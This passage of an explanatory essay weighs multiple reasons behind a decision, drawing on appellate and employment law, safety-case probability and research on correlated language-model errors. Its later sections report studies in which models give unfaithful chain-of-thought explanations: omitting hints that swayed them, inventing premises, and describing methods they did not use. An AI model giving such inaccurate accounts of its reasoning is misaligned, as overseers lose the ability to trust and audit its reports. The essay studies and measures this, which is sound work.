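A second ground also makes a decision harder to overturn. In an appeal from a conviction for possession, Judge Kelsey held that an appellant who challenges only one of two alternative grounds gives up any review of the decision. Even if the challenge is right, the other ground still supports the decision, so the appellant has to find a fault in every ground.

Kelsey required that the unchallenged ground be legally capable of supporting the decision by itself. Otherwise a court could protect a bad decision by adding an irrelevant remark that nobody disputed. A manager who reviews an AI agent's refusals needs the same safeguard. If Maya shows that she was authorised but doesn't dispute the agent's second ground, that the request came at midnight, the manager should still check whether the policy allows refusal for that reason alone. *Samara* leaves open whether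 an unchallenged ground also binds the loser in later cases.

### Grounds that come too late

In the cases discussed so far, the court stated both grounds in its decision. Government agencies face a further rule about grounds supplied after the decision. Under the rule from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), known as the *Chenery* rule, a court must judge an agency's action "solely by the grounds invoked by the agency". If those grounds are inadequate, the court cannot uphold the decision on a better ground. It normally sends the matter back for the agency to decide again.

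In *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to an order with several findings, some of them faulty. Harry Calcutt ran a Michigan bank whose largest borrowers, a group of 19 family businesses, stopped repaying $38 million in loans. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises banks, barred him from banking and fined him $125,000 for mishandling those loans. The statute allows a ban only if the misconduct harmed the bank or its depositors, or benefited the person responsible, and the FDIC found three harms.

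| Harm that the FDIC found | What the appeals court decided |
|---|---|
| The bank wrote off $30,000 of one loan | Calcutt was responsible |
| The bank lost $6.4 million on other loans | Calcutt was responsible for only part of it |
| The bank paid for investigators, auditors and lawyers | These were normal business costs, not a harm under the statute |

The appeals court also found that the FDIC had used too loose a test of causation. It upheld the ban and the fine anyway, by two votes to one, because it saw enough evidence to support them. The Supreme Court reversed because the choice of penalty belonged to the FDIC, which had never considered whether the smaller set of harms justified the same penalty.

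The $30,000 loss may have been enough to permit a ban, but the law did not require one. The agency believed Calcutt had cost the bank millions, and might have treated him more leniently if it had known he was responsible for less. The Supreme Court recognises a narrow exception for cases where there is no doubt what the agency would do, and has applied it where the agency had no choice. *Mt. Healthy* similarly distinguished what the school board could have done to Doyle from what it would have done.

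The FDIC had not presented the three harms as stacked reasons, and it never claimed that it would have imposed the same penalty for the $30,000 alone. *Calcutt* therefore does not decide what happens when an agency makes that claim in advance and one of its grounds then fails. A decision-maker has good reason to say which of its grounds it considers sufficient, because that would at least address the question the FDIC left unanswered. Pretext cases raise a separate problem, because a false ground may cast doubt on the true ones.

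*Chenery Unmasked* argues that the *Chenery* rule is too rigid, because an explanation written after a decision is sometimes a sensible basis for upholding it. It also argues that courts already evade the rule when it produces silly results. Judges invented the rule to make agencies take responsibility and to save courts work, and the Constitution does not require it. The article proposes that courts instead decide case by case whether to accept a late reason.

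Both the rule and its exception are useful for the file agent. Suppose the agent's only stated ground on Monday was that Maya was not authorised, and she proves that she was. If the company then argues that her request came at a suspicious hour, that is a ground the agent never acted on. The policy allows refusals at night but does not require them, so the company should have the agent decide the request again. If the company instead points out that releasing the file would give personal data to an outsider, the policy requires refusal and a second decision would be a formality, though the company should still admit that the ground is new.

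### Borrowing these rules for AI

These doctrines depend on institutions that an AI agent lacks. When Alito trusts a court's second ground, he trusts a judge who heard both sides argue about it and knew that a higher court might review the decision. The agent that refuses Maya has heard no argument that the file is safe to send. She usually cannot appeal, and no settled doctrine of precedent makes one refusal binding on the next. The worry that a decision-maker takes less care over a ground it doesn't need therefore applies more strongly to the agent than to a court.

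The company can still apply the distinction between precedent and issue preclusion, because the agent's second ground combines a rule that personal data may not go outside the company with a factual claim that the file contains personal data. The company should hold the agent to that rule in every later case, just as courts are bound by each of their grounds under *Woods*. Otherwise the agent could escape its commitments by adding more reasons.

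The claim about the file deserves less trust. Suppose Maya gets her approval, and on Friday asks to send the same file to a different consultant. The agent should scan the file again instead of refusing because of Monday's finding. Its software may have mistaken product codes for phone numbers, and Maya had no reason to object on Monday. Courts avoid hearing an issue twice partly because trials are slow and expensive, but scanning a file again takes almost no time or money.

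Under the approach in comment o, if a manager reviews Monday's refusal, confirms that Maya was not authorised and stops there, the log should show that nobody has checked the second ground. Otherwise, a later reader may assume that the manager approved both.

The company also has to decide which of the agent's statements can become rules. The Ninth Circuit's judges worried about colleagues who settle questions that a case does not raise, and a language model can do this unintentionally by adding a sweeping remark to a refusal. If the agent tells Maya that freelancers may never receive company files, but the written policy contains no such rule, the remark is dictum, and later agents should not follow it unless the people who wrote the policy adopt it as a rule.

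## How much a second reason adds and a false one takes away

A manager reviewing Monday's refusal may have time to check only one of the agent's two reasons. The manager then has to judge how much safer the refusal is with two reasons than with one, and how far to trust the unchecked reason if the checked one is wrong. Both judgments depend on how often the agent's reasons are *sound*, meaning true and enough under the policy to justify refusing.

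Suppose each of the two reasons is sound with probability 0.7, independently of the other. Both fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the refusal has at least one sound reason with probability 0.91. For *n* independent reasons, each sound with probability *p*, the probability that at least one is sound is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A third reason raises the 0.91 to 0.973 and a fourth raises it to 0.992, so each reason adds less than the one before.

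The probabilities of linked reasons are multiplied instead. The agent's data-protection ground needs both the personal data and the outside recipient. If the agent is right about each fact with probability 0.7, the ground holds with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Listing the two facts as if each were enough would make the ground seem to hold with probability 0.91. If the agent is also right about Maya's authorisation with probability 0.7, the refusal is justified with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.51 ≈ 0.85.

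### When the answer came first

These figures assume that reasons fail independently, but the reasons one agent gives for one answer often don't. If the agent decided to refuse because of the file's name and then looked for support, all its reasons come from the same biased search.

Suppose this happens in 30% of refusals, and a reason found this way is sound with probability 0.2. In the other 70%, the agent applies the policy properly and each reason is sound with probability 0.9. Within each group, the reasons fail independently. These numbers are invented, but the calculation would be the same with measured ones.

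| | Answer fixed first (30%) | Policy applied properly (70%) | All refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One given reason is sound | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69 |
| Two reasons both fail | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.20 |
| At least one of two is sound | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

A manager who knew only that 69% of the agent's reasons were sound, and assumed the reasons were independent, would expect at least one of two to be sound with probability 1 − 0.31² = 0.90. The actual probability is 0.80, so the second reason adds about half as much as the manager would expect. The agent would need five reasons to reach 0.90.

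Now suppose Maya proves that she was authorised. A reason fails with probability 0.31, of which 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 comes from refusals that the agent decided on first and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 from the rest. The probability that the agent decided on its answer first therefore rises from 0.30 to 0.24 ÷ 0.31 = 0.77. The probability that its other reason is sound falls from 0.69 to 0.77 × 0.2 + 0.23 × 0.9 = 0.36, although nobody has found anything wrong with that reason. If Maya had turned out not to be authorised, that probability would have risen to 0.84.

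A long list of reasons can be worse than a short one. If the agent gives five reasons and two prove false, the chance that it chose its answer before its reasons is 0.96, and the chance that any of the remaining three is sound is 0.51. An agent that gave a single unchecked reason would deserve more confidence.

The drop depends on why the reason was false. An out-of-date access list would mislead the agent equally often whether or not it had already decided to refuse, so if the manager traces the mistake to the list, the other reason stays at 0.69. A false reason also reduces trust only in reasons that people have to take on the agent's word. If the manager opens the file and finds customers' phone numbers going to an outside consultant, the data-protection reason holds however poor the agent's record is.

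A shared origin has the opposite effect on linked reasons, which must both hold. In this example, it raises the probability that both hold from 0.48 under independence to 0.58, because sound reasons also tend to occur together.

### A "bagful" of reasons

Judges in US employment cases make a similar inference without numbers. An employee who claims discrimination often has no direct proof. Once the employee has made a basic case, the employer must offer a legitimate reason for its decision, and the employee can then try to show that this reason is a pretext. If no reasonable jury could agree with the employee, the judge can end the case before trial by granting summary judgment.

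In *Fuentes v. Perskie* (1994), the Third Circuit set out what an employee must do when the employer gives several reasons. Luis Fuentes, who is Puerto Rican, ran the affirmative action division of New Jersey's casino regulator. The regulator abolished his job in a reorganisation and gave a similar new one to someone else. It faulted his leadership, his management, his dealings with colleagues and casinos, and his conduct, which it said included a brawl.

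As a general rule, the employee must cast doubt on each of the employer's reasons. This makes sense if any one of them could have produced the decision, and it resembles the duty to appeal against every ground of a judgment. But the rule also gives employers an incentive to add reasons, since the employee has to rebut each one.

A footnote limits that reward. If an employer offers "a bagful of legitimate reasons" and the employee casts substantial doubt on "a fair number of them", the employee may not need to discredit the rest. The Third Circuit explained that the failed reasons may damage the employer's credibility so badly that a jury could disbelieve the others, even without specific evidence against them. A loss of credibility also caused the drop from 0.69 to 0.36.

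Fuentes himself lost because he had not cast enough doubt on any of the reasons. He complained that the regulator had documented them only after deciding, but the court thought this was sensible preparation for a likely lawsuit.

The exception for bagfuls of reasons is narrow. In the Third Circuit's *Kautz v. Met-Pro Corporation* (2005), a pump manufacturer had laid off Richard Kautz, one of its six regional sales managers, just after he turned 64. The company justified its decision with two sales statistics and several recent criticisms in his personnel file. Kautz discredited one statistic, sales by region, because an executive admitted that the managers "didn't have control over these numbers". The court held that discrediting this statistic did not make the company's other reasons unbelievable.

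It contrasted this with an earlier case in which an employer accused a worker of giving away drinks on several days when she was on jury duty. She had also damaged the credibility of key witnesses and produced evidence of retaliation, so the court saw no need to examine every complaint about her lateness and grooming. A detailed accusation about someone who wasn't there is harder to explain as an honest mistake than a poor statistic is.

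Judge Sloviter, dissenting in *Kautz*, thought the surviving statistic was suspect too. It compared each manager's sales with that manager's own sales a year earlier, and the three top sellers from the earlier year came out worst. If nobody has properly tested an agent's remaining reasons, an auditor who accepts them because only one has failed could make the mistake she feared.

Giving different reasons is not suspicious in itself, but giving contradictory ones can be. In *Hare v. Denver Merchandise Mart, Inc.* (2007), a nonbinding order, the Tenth Circuit considered the dismissal of a general manager of nearly thirty years. One executive testified that the dismissal had nothing to do with the manager's performance, while others testified that he wasn't doing his job. The court accepted that people who decide together may have different reasons, but it sent the age discrimination claim to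 a jury because these reasons contradicted each other.

### Last of 43

A reason can also be true but explain too little. In the Third Circuit's *Tomasso v. The Boeing Company* (2006), Boeing was cutting costs at the site where Joseph Tomasso checked the quality of suppliers' parts. Managers rated the 43 people in his department from one to five in nine categories. Boeing laid off the seven with the lowest totals, including Tomasso, whose 21 points were the lowest of all. He was 59 and had worked there for 39 years.

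Tomasso sued for age discrimination. All seven people chosen were over 40, but only five people in the department were under 40, so a random choice of seven would have included none of them about 39% of the time. The case therefore depended mainly on Boeing's reasons.

The company's main reason was that Tomasso had no interest in a new type of inspection, which assessed a supplier's production capacity instead of its finished parts. His manager, Joseph Wood, said this explained Tomasso's low scores in at least four categories. Tomasso denied saying he was uninterested. He pointed out that Wood's review of his work that year recorded that he had met his goals. He also cited his work on moving his largest supplier to the new inspections. Wood also testified that Tomasso had refused to share his technical knowledge and had asked to be left alone. Tomasso denied saying that too.

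If a jury believed Tomasso on both points, Boeing would have two explanations left. Wood said that Tomasso kept incomplete folders on his suppliers, and that he was hard to reach and missed weekly meetings.

| Category | Score | Remaining explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | 1 | Hard to reach, missed meetings |
| Organisational skills | 2 | Incomplete folders |
| Quality of work | 2 | None |
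| Quantity of work | 2 | None |
| Leadership | 2 | None |
| Attitude | 2 | None |
| Teamwork | 2 | None |
| Problem solving | 3 | None |
| Technical competence | 5 | None |

Boeing's form described a three as "acceptable". If Tomasso had scored three in the five categories where no explanation remained for his twos, his total would have been 26. The Third Circuit reasoned that a jury could believe the folders and meetings played some part and still find that they did not explain the layoff. It let the case go to trial without deciding whether Boeing had discriminated.

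Judge Roth dissented, arguing that a company making layoffs has to choose among good employees, so skipping optional meetings is a plausible reason to rank someone below his colleagues. This is a fair point about ranking, but it does not show that missing those meetings was enough to put him last.

The scores are cumulative reasons, like the time of day, device and wording that led an agent to block a transfer. If the device turns out to be familiar and the wording normal, the company must show that the time alone would have been enough reason to block the transfer.

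Pretext law fits AI agents less well on the question of motive. When an employer gives a false reason, a jury may infer that the employer was hiding discrimination. A language model can give a false reason even when there is no hidden motive, so the false reason is better evidence that the model's explanations are unreliable than that it had a forbidden motive. An auditor can test for such a motive directly by changing the fact suspected of influencing the decision and repeating the request.

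### Why the number of reasons says little

Before anyone checks the reasons, a long list of them is a good sign to a manager only if the writer couldn't easily have produced the same list for a wrong answer.

Suppose 80% of an agent's refusals are right, so the odds that a given refusal is right are 4 to 1. The agent then gives five plausible reasons for one refusal. To update the odds, its manager needs to know how often the agent gives five plausible reasons when it is right and how often it does so when it is wrong. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, and multiplying the original odds by that ratio gives the new odds.

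| Writer | Gives five plausible reasons when right | Gives five plausible reasons when wrong | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the refusal is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk who lists only what the clerk has checked | 60% | 10% | 6 | 96% |
| Fluent agent | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 81% |

The clerk's list raises the odds from 4:1 to 24:1, while the agent's list barely changes them. A manager who treated each of the agent's five reasons as separate evidence that doubled the odds would raise them to 128:1 and become 99% confident.

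Fluent agents of this kind exist, since language models can justify contradictory answers to the same question. Their lists are still some evidence, as dkl9 argued about clever arguers, but a likelihood ratio of 1.06 is very weak. The manager would learn more from a list of fewer than five reasons. The agent gives fewer than five in 5% of right refusals and 10% of wrong ones, so a shorter list has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lowers the chance that the refusal is right to 67%.

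*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends a test of this kind for the evidence engineers use to show that a system is safe. One of its measures is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is zero when the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false.

Checking a reason helps because it could turn out to be true or false. If the manager finds personal data in the file, that is strong evidence for the refusal, because most files the agent should release contain none. The number of reasons on the agent's list is much weaker evidence because it hardly varies.

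### Safety arguments with two legs

Engineers often give two separate arguments that a critical system is safe, in case one is flawed. They call each one a *leg* of a multi-legged argument. The builders of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used two legs for the software that shuts down the reactor. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) tried to work out how much a second leg adds.

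One of their examples is a claim that a system fails less than once in a thousand demands. If it passes 4,603 tests without a failure, engineers can be 99% confident in the claim, provided the tests represent real use. If they are only 99% sure of that assumption, their doubt about the claim rises from 1% to about 2%. More tests of the same kind can't remove the doubt about the assumption, but a different argument might.

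Bloomfield and Littlewood then take two similar legs. In each, the assumptions have a 0.1 chance of being false, and even if they hold, the evidence leaves a 0.1 chance that the claim is false. They treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, so one leg leaves a doubt of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19, or 81% confidence. With two legs, they treat the claim as false only if both sets of assumptions fail, and otherwise give the pair no more credit than one leg whose assumptions hold.

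| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Doubt with two legs | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (they always fail together) | 0.190 | 81% |
| 0.05 | 0.145 | 85.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.109 | 89.1% |

A second argument adds nothing if it always fails along with the first, but one of a different kind can add a lot. In another of their examples, testing alone gives 81% confidence, and a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification gives 90%. Together they give 98.1%, if their assumptions fail independently.

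Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that the assumptions behind separate lines of argument, or "legs", usually fail independently. If engineers learned that their tests did not represent real use, they might also wonder whether they had understood the requirements well enough to write the specification. The failure of one leg then gives reason to doubt the other, even though nobody was biased or had anything to hide.

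Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a fuller probability model of an argument with two legs, testing and proof. The proof relies on the specification being correct, and the tests rely on an *oracle*, the procedure that decides whether each test result is right. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is more likely to be wrong too. For one set of beliefs, either leg alone left a doubt of 0.12 and the two together left 0.045, so the second leg removed almost two thirds of the doubt the first had left.

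With other starting beliefs, successful tests lowered confidence in the system. In one case, 17,921 tests without a failure lowered it from 0.996 to 0.668. So many successes could mean that the system was excellent, or that the oracle was broken and missed the failures. Under the beliefs in that example, the result raised the probability of a broken oracle more than that of an excellent system.

A second leg can also lower confidence when each leg raises it alone.

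| Evidence | Confidence in the safety claim |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8001 |
| Successful proof only | 0.9659 |
| 10,006 tests without a failure only | 0.9996 |
| Both | 0.9671 |

The expert in this example initially thought that the system was probably good enough but had only about a 1% chance of being flawless, and that a proof attempt against a correct specification would almost always expose a flaw. So when the proof succeeded, either the system was flawless or the specification was wrong. The chance that the specification was wrong rose from about 0.04% after the tests to 3.7%. A wrong specification probably meant a wrong oracle too, so the clean test results were no longer very reassuring.

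Littlewood and Wright found these cases by searching for extreme numbers. They concede that some of the beliefs look unrealistic and take no position on whether real experts would ever hold them. But something similar could happen with the file agent. Suppose it cites personal data as a backup reason in every refusal for a month, including one for the canteen menu. Each citation seems to support its refusal, but together they suggest that the agent's scanner is broken.

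More recent advice for engineers includes simple formulas and warnings about dependence. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts left by two independent legs of an argument, so 95% confidence from testing and 90% from software analysis combine to give 99.5%. They then multiply that by the confidence that the legs are diverse and independent. If that confidence is 90%, the result is 89.5%, which is less than testing gave alone. Two legs that each give 49% confidence combine to give 74% if they are independent, but the true figure could range from 49% if they overlap completely to 98% if they don't overlap at all.

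Safety engineers have an advantage over the file agent's manager because they can choose two different kinds of argument in advance and write down what each assumes. When an agent gives both of its reasons in one reply, the manager has no such assurance that they are separate.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured how often different language models are wrong on the same questions. This is only indirect evidence about two reasons in one reply. But those reasons come from the same model and prompt, so their errors may well be more correlated than errors in different models' answers.

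*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate models may therefore be no more independent as checks on one another.

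The overlap can be even greater in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Similarly, a list of 15 reasons may be very likely to contain a sound one, but this is little help to someone who has to know which one to act on.

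Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It puts the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3.

Asking one model several times may not help either, because it may repeat the same error each time. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the US law school admission exam and found that the strongest ones repeated their few mistakes in all five attempts. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, taking the majority of GPT-5's five answers corrected only 18. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers drawn separately from the same model were more likely to match with reasoning on.

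Checking one model with another company's model helps less than one might hope. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), Gorbett, Shaham and Jana had pairs of models judge the same claims, and up to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false. They also tested simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. They also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two votes.

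Their formula for shared error also works for an agent's reasons. If two reasons fail with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their failures have correlation *ρ*, both fail with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

When the two reasons are equally reliable, a correlation of 0.48, for example, removes 48% of what the second reason would have added if the two were independent. If one reason then proves false, the probability that the other is sound also falls by 48%. The example in which the agent fixed 30% of its answers first has this correlation. In the table, each reason has a 0.69 probability of being sound, and only the correlation changes.

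| Correlation between failures | Where a similar figure comes from | At least one of two reasons is sound | The other reason is sound after one proves false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independence | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | Pairs of models judging claims, in Gorbett and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 0.48 | The agent that fixes 30% of its answers first | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 0.77 | Forecasts, in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.74 | 0.16 |

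The comparison is rough, especially for forecasts, which can be wrong by different amounts. A company could replace these figures with its own by checking both reasons in a few hundred of the agent's refusals and counting how often they fail together. If they usually fail together, the company could have separate software look up the requester and scan the file, so that one mistake by the agent is less likely to make both reasons fail.

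## Whether a model's stated reasons produced its answer

The agent that settled on 30% of its answers before looking for reasons was hypothetical, but real language models do something similar, and researchers have tried to measure how often. They mostly study the chain of thought, and they test whether a stated reason caused the answer, not whether it justifies it.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

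One way to test a stated reason is to add something to the prompt that is likely to sway the model's answer, then check whether the model's explanation includes it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations always left out the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

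Another test is to cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence and ask for an answer, as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the model had probably settled on it before writing the rest. The researchers warned that this doesn't prove the reasoning is unfaithful, because a model can settle on an answer first and still describe its reasons correctly.

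Later models acknowledge hints more often, but not reliably. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Chen and colleagues put a suggested answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues also describe how Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation inside a model. Given a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4, the model worked backwards from 4 and invented an intermediate value that would produce that answer.

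The same researchers found a harmless version of this in simple addition. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by using memorised patterns for numbers of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying. That method justifies the answer, but it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached it.

### The same answer to opposite questions

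Because planted hints are artificial, experiments that use them don't show whether models rationalize when nobody is trying to mislead them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) tested this without hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one film came out later than another and whether the second came out later than the first. The answer to exactly one question in each pair is yes. They asked 15 models from six developers every question ten times.

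In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no, explaining that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. By that reasoning the salt flat is south of the river, but the model also answered no when asked whether it is. This time it argued that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense. Over 200 repetitions of each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

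Here the model switched its standard, but other models kept the standard and changed the facts, for example by giving the same film different release dates in their answers to the two questions. In the median model, 45% of the unfaithful pairs involved a switch of argument and 52% involved changed facts alone. Changed facts are weaker evidence of rationalization, since rewording a question might itself change which facts the model gives. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs the model used the same facts and argued differently. They also found that the models' internal activity partly encoded the bias before any reasoning began.

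A pair of questions counted as unfaithful only if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other. The model also had to tend towards yes or no on that type of question, and its wrong answers had to match that tendency.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 1.84% |
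| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 0.04% |

The lowest figure is two pairs out of 4,834. A "thinking" model writes a long chain of thought before it responds. These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, several generations ago, and current ones would probably do better on this test. But a pair can count only if the model gets one of the questions wrong, so a model that answers every question about release dates correctly will pass however it arrives at its answers.

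Newer models did not always contradict themselves less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking was about as accurate as Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 but four times as likely to contradict itself. When Arcuschin and colleagues let the thinking version write up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments) instead of 1,024, it contradicted itself slightly more often. It made up reasons for answering yes or no to some questions that it had declined to answer under the shorter limit for lack of information.

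They also found cases where a model reached a correct answer but gave a false account of how. One problem, from a hard university mathematics competition called the Putnam, was to find every positive whole number *n* for which 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking tried one example for *n* = 2, which failed. It then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. Its final answer, *n* = 1, is right, but its response contains no such examination. In a fresh conversation, the same model judged the step obviously invalid.

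### Reading the answer before the reasoning

If a model's answer is already fixed before it starts reasoning, its internal activity at that point should contain traces of the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this in five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They asked four kinds of yes-or-no questions and recorded each model's internal activity just before its reasoning started. They then calculated the average difference in activity between yes and no answers, and used it to predict the answers to new questions.

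The table gives the chance that this method scores a random yes case above a random no case. Guessing would achieve 50%.

| Task | Range across the five models |
|---|---|
| Does this historical statement contain an anachronism? | 99–100% |
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 99–100% |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 81–96% |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 69–88% |

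Reasoning helped most on the logic questions, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%. It made almost no difference to that model's accuracy on anachronisms. So the answer was hardest to predict in advance on the questions the model needed to work out.

Cox and colleagues then steered the models towards wrong answers by adding the yes-or-no difference to their internal activity as they wrote. This reversed answers more often than a push of the same size in a random direction. The written reasoning adapted to the new answer in two main ways. The model invented a premise, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, or it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. Stronger pushes more often produced both faults together.

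An auditor could catch either fault in the file agent's reasoning, by opening the file to check whether it holds personal data or by reading the reasoning carefully to check whether the conclusion follows. But the experiment forced the models into wrong answers, which can't be defended with both true premises and valid logic. When an agent settles on a refusal that happens to be right, it can defend the refusal with true facts and valid logic, and neither check will reveal that it chose the refusal before it found the reasons.

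Cox and colleagues acknowledge that the push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so some of the effect may have come from changing that answer directly. They also tested one reasoning model, which is trained to deliberate before answering. They could partly read its answer in advance but had little success in changing it.

### Which models depend on what they write

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' answers before and after reasoning. The questions covered common sense, law school admission test material and graduate-level science.

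| Type of model | How developers train it | Answers that changed after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | On examples and human feedback, to follow instructions | 25% |
| Reasoning | With further rewards for solving problems step by step | 24% |
| Distilled | On reasoning texts written by a stronger model | 65% |

The distilled models relied on their reasoning and often corrected a wrong first answer. The instruction-tuned models mostly seemed to justify an answer they already had. Their confidence in the final answer barely changed during the reasoning on most tasks, though it changed more on the hard science questions. The reasoning models also rarely changed their answers, but more of their changes were corrections.

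The researchers also chose an answer at random and added a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. In two of the distilled models, the reasoning often led step by step to that answer without acknowledging the remark. The reasoning models' confidence in the suggested answer was high from the start and stayed level even when they openly credited the professor. Reasoning can therefore affect an answer without mentioning what influenced it, and it can also report the influence without affecting the answer. The file agent might be set to refuse Maya for lack of authorisation before it writes any reasoning, and its explanation could still be accurate.

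*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers that stay the same with or without reasoning mostly occur where the model has a strong initial belief, while unfaithful reasoning is more likely where its belief is weak. If refusals follow the same pattern, an auditor should examine explanations of borderline refusals most closely.

### Unfaithful or only incomplete

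The hint experiments count a model as unfaithful if its explanation leaves out the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave something out and still be right about the rest. A model's computation is spread across many parts working at once, so a few paragraphs of prose have to omit most of it.

The researchers first repeated the standard test on three small models, using as the hint a professor's suggestion, a hidden label containing the answer, or black squares marking it. At least 80% of the reasoning texts counted as unfaithful in every setting. In one of several further tests, the researchers replaced each of those texts with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so the texts had contributed to those answers even though they never mentioned the hint.

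In another test, researchers removed the professor's suggestion from the question but kept the reasoning the model had written under its influence. The suggested answer was still more likely than with the model's original reasoning. The text carried part of the suggestion's effect without mentioning it, which a justification written purely after the fact could not do.

Their main evidence for incompleteness is a measure called *faithful@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* reasoning texts acknowledges the hint. They had each model answer a question 128 times. If *n* of the attempts end in the suggested answer, and *c* of those acknowledge the hint, then

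faithful@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* texts from *n*. The idea is that a model which merely ran out of room will mention the hint sooner or later, while one that cannot report it never will. With the professor's suggestion, Gemma 3 4B came close to 0.9 at *k* = 16, though the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the hidden label or the black squares, extra attempts hardly helped any of the three. A larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, improved with all three hints.

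A high score is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose a model gives the suggested answer in 40 attempts and acknowledges the hint in only four of them.

| Texts read (*k*) | Chance that at least one acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 0.88 |

Maya reads one explanation rather than sixteen, and nine times out of ten it would omit the hint. The measurements are also unreliable because a language model decided which texts acknowledged the hint. According to human labels, only 36% of the texts it selected did, and it found only 31% of those that did. Zaman and Srivastava reached the same conclusions when they repeated two of their other tests on texts that contained no words from the hint, but the faithful@k figures still depend on the language model's judgments.

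Their distinction between two ways a model might omit an influence is still sound, and it matters for an agent that gives one reason. The model may follow a single line of reasoning and write down only part of it, or it may follow several lines at once and write down one, which resembles the overdetermined refusal. Their method cannot distinguish between the two cases.

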